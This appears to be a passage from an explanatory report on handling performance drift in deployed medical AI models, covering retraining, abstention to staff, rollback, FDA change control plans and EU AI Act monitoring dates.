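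Using only the newest data has its own risks. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) points out that a model trained on a recent window may rely on newly added inputs and get worse if a hospital later removes them. A model trained on the whole history has also seen patients without those inputs. Guan and colleagues warn that updates can make a model forget rare conditions. Mixing old cases into the new training data is one way to limit this.

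Developers should therefore compare the old and new models on the same cases before switching, both overall and in each group for which they have a requirement. The comparison should include old cases if patients like those may return. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a replacement's performance on the original population can change unpredictably even when P(Y|X) has stayed the same. It proposes deciding whether to release the new model using a score based on how much the inputs and the model have changed.

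### What to do in the meantime

Finding the cause and validating a repair can take months. Until then, the hospital can let the model abstain on cases where it does badly and return these to staff. If staff predict 75% of emergency readmissions correctly, handing them all emergency patients raises overall accuracy from 80% to

0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 75% = 84%

Staff then have to assess 400 of every 1,000 patients. The hospital could reduce this work by returning only the cases in which the model has low confidence, but that would miss cases in which the model is confidently wrong, as it can be when it relies on a shortcut. If a shortcut is suspected, it is safer to return every case that contains the suspected cue.

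Rolling back to an earlier version helps if the trouble began with an update. It is a poor response to concept drift because the earlier version is usually even more out of date. If no version is good enough, the hospital can use a simple rule or switch the model off. But it should consider what patients would lose without the model, because even one that is 80% accurate may be better than the alternative.

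Solozobov proposes deciding in advance how to respond to an alarm. Depending on its severity and the type of decision, the response ranges from more manual review through a more cautious policy to a full rollback. Rotalinti and colleagues base the response mainly on the speed and size of the drift. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic system may justify suspending it and notifying the authorities, while a slow, small one may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

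### What the rules require

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a device significantly. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain changes authorised in advance. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the maker can then make each covered change without a new marketing application. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Rotalinti and colleagues add that it includes a way to reverse updates that worsen performance.

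The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A predetermined plan suits changes the maker can foresee, such as a yearly recalibration. It is less useful for fixing a shortcut that nobody suspected, because the fix may fall outside the plan and need a new application.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates. Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, apply from December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply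 from August 2, 2028.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The duty to monitor after release is in a later chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed. In practice, the duty will probably start on the same dates as those rules. Medical devices already have to meet the monitoring requirements of medical device law. Solozobov also points out that the Act's monitoring requirements don't specify how to monitor a system whose correct answers arrive late, which is the bank's main difficulty.

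### How many models anyone monitors

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. The 9% figure doesn't measure how many hospitals check their models, because a hospital can monitor a tool whose maker has no plan, and some plans may never be carried out.

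Some hospitals may also lack a reliable accuracy figure to compare with. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, 64% of which had no peer-reviewed evidence. A hospital that buys a product without such evidence has to measure the product's accuracy on local patients at the start. Otherwise it won't be able to tell later whether the product has become worse or was never as good as the seller claimed.
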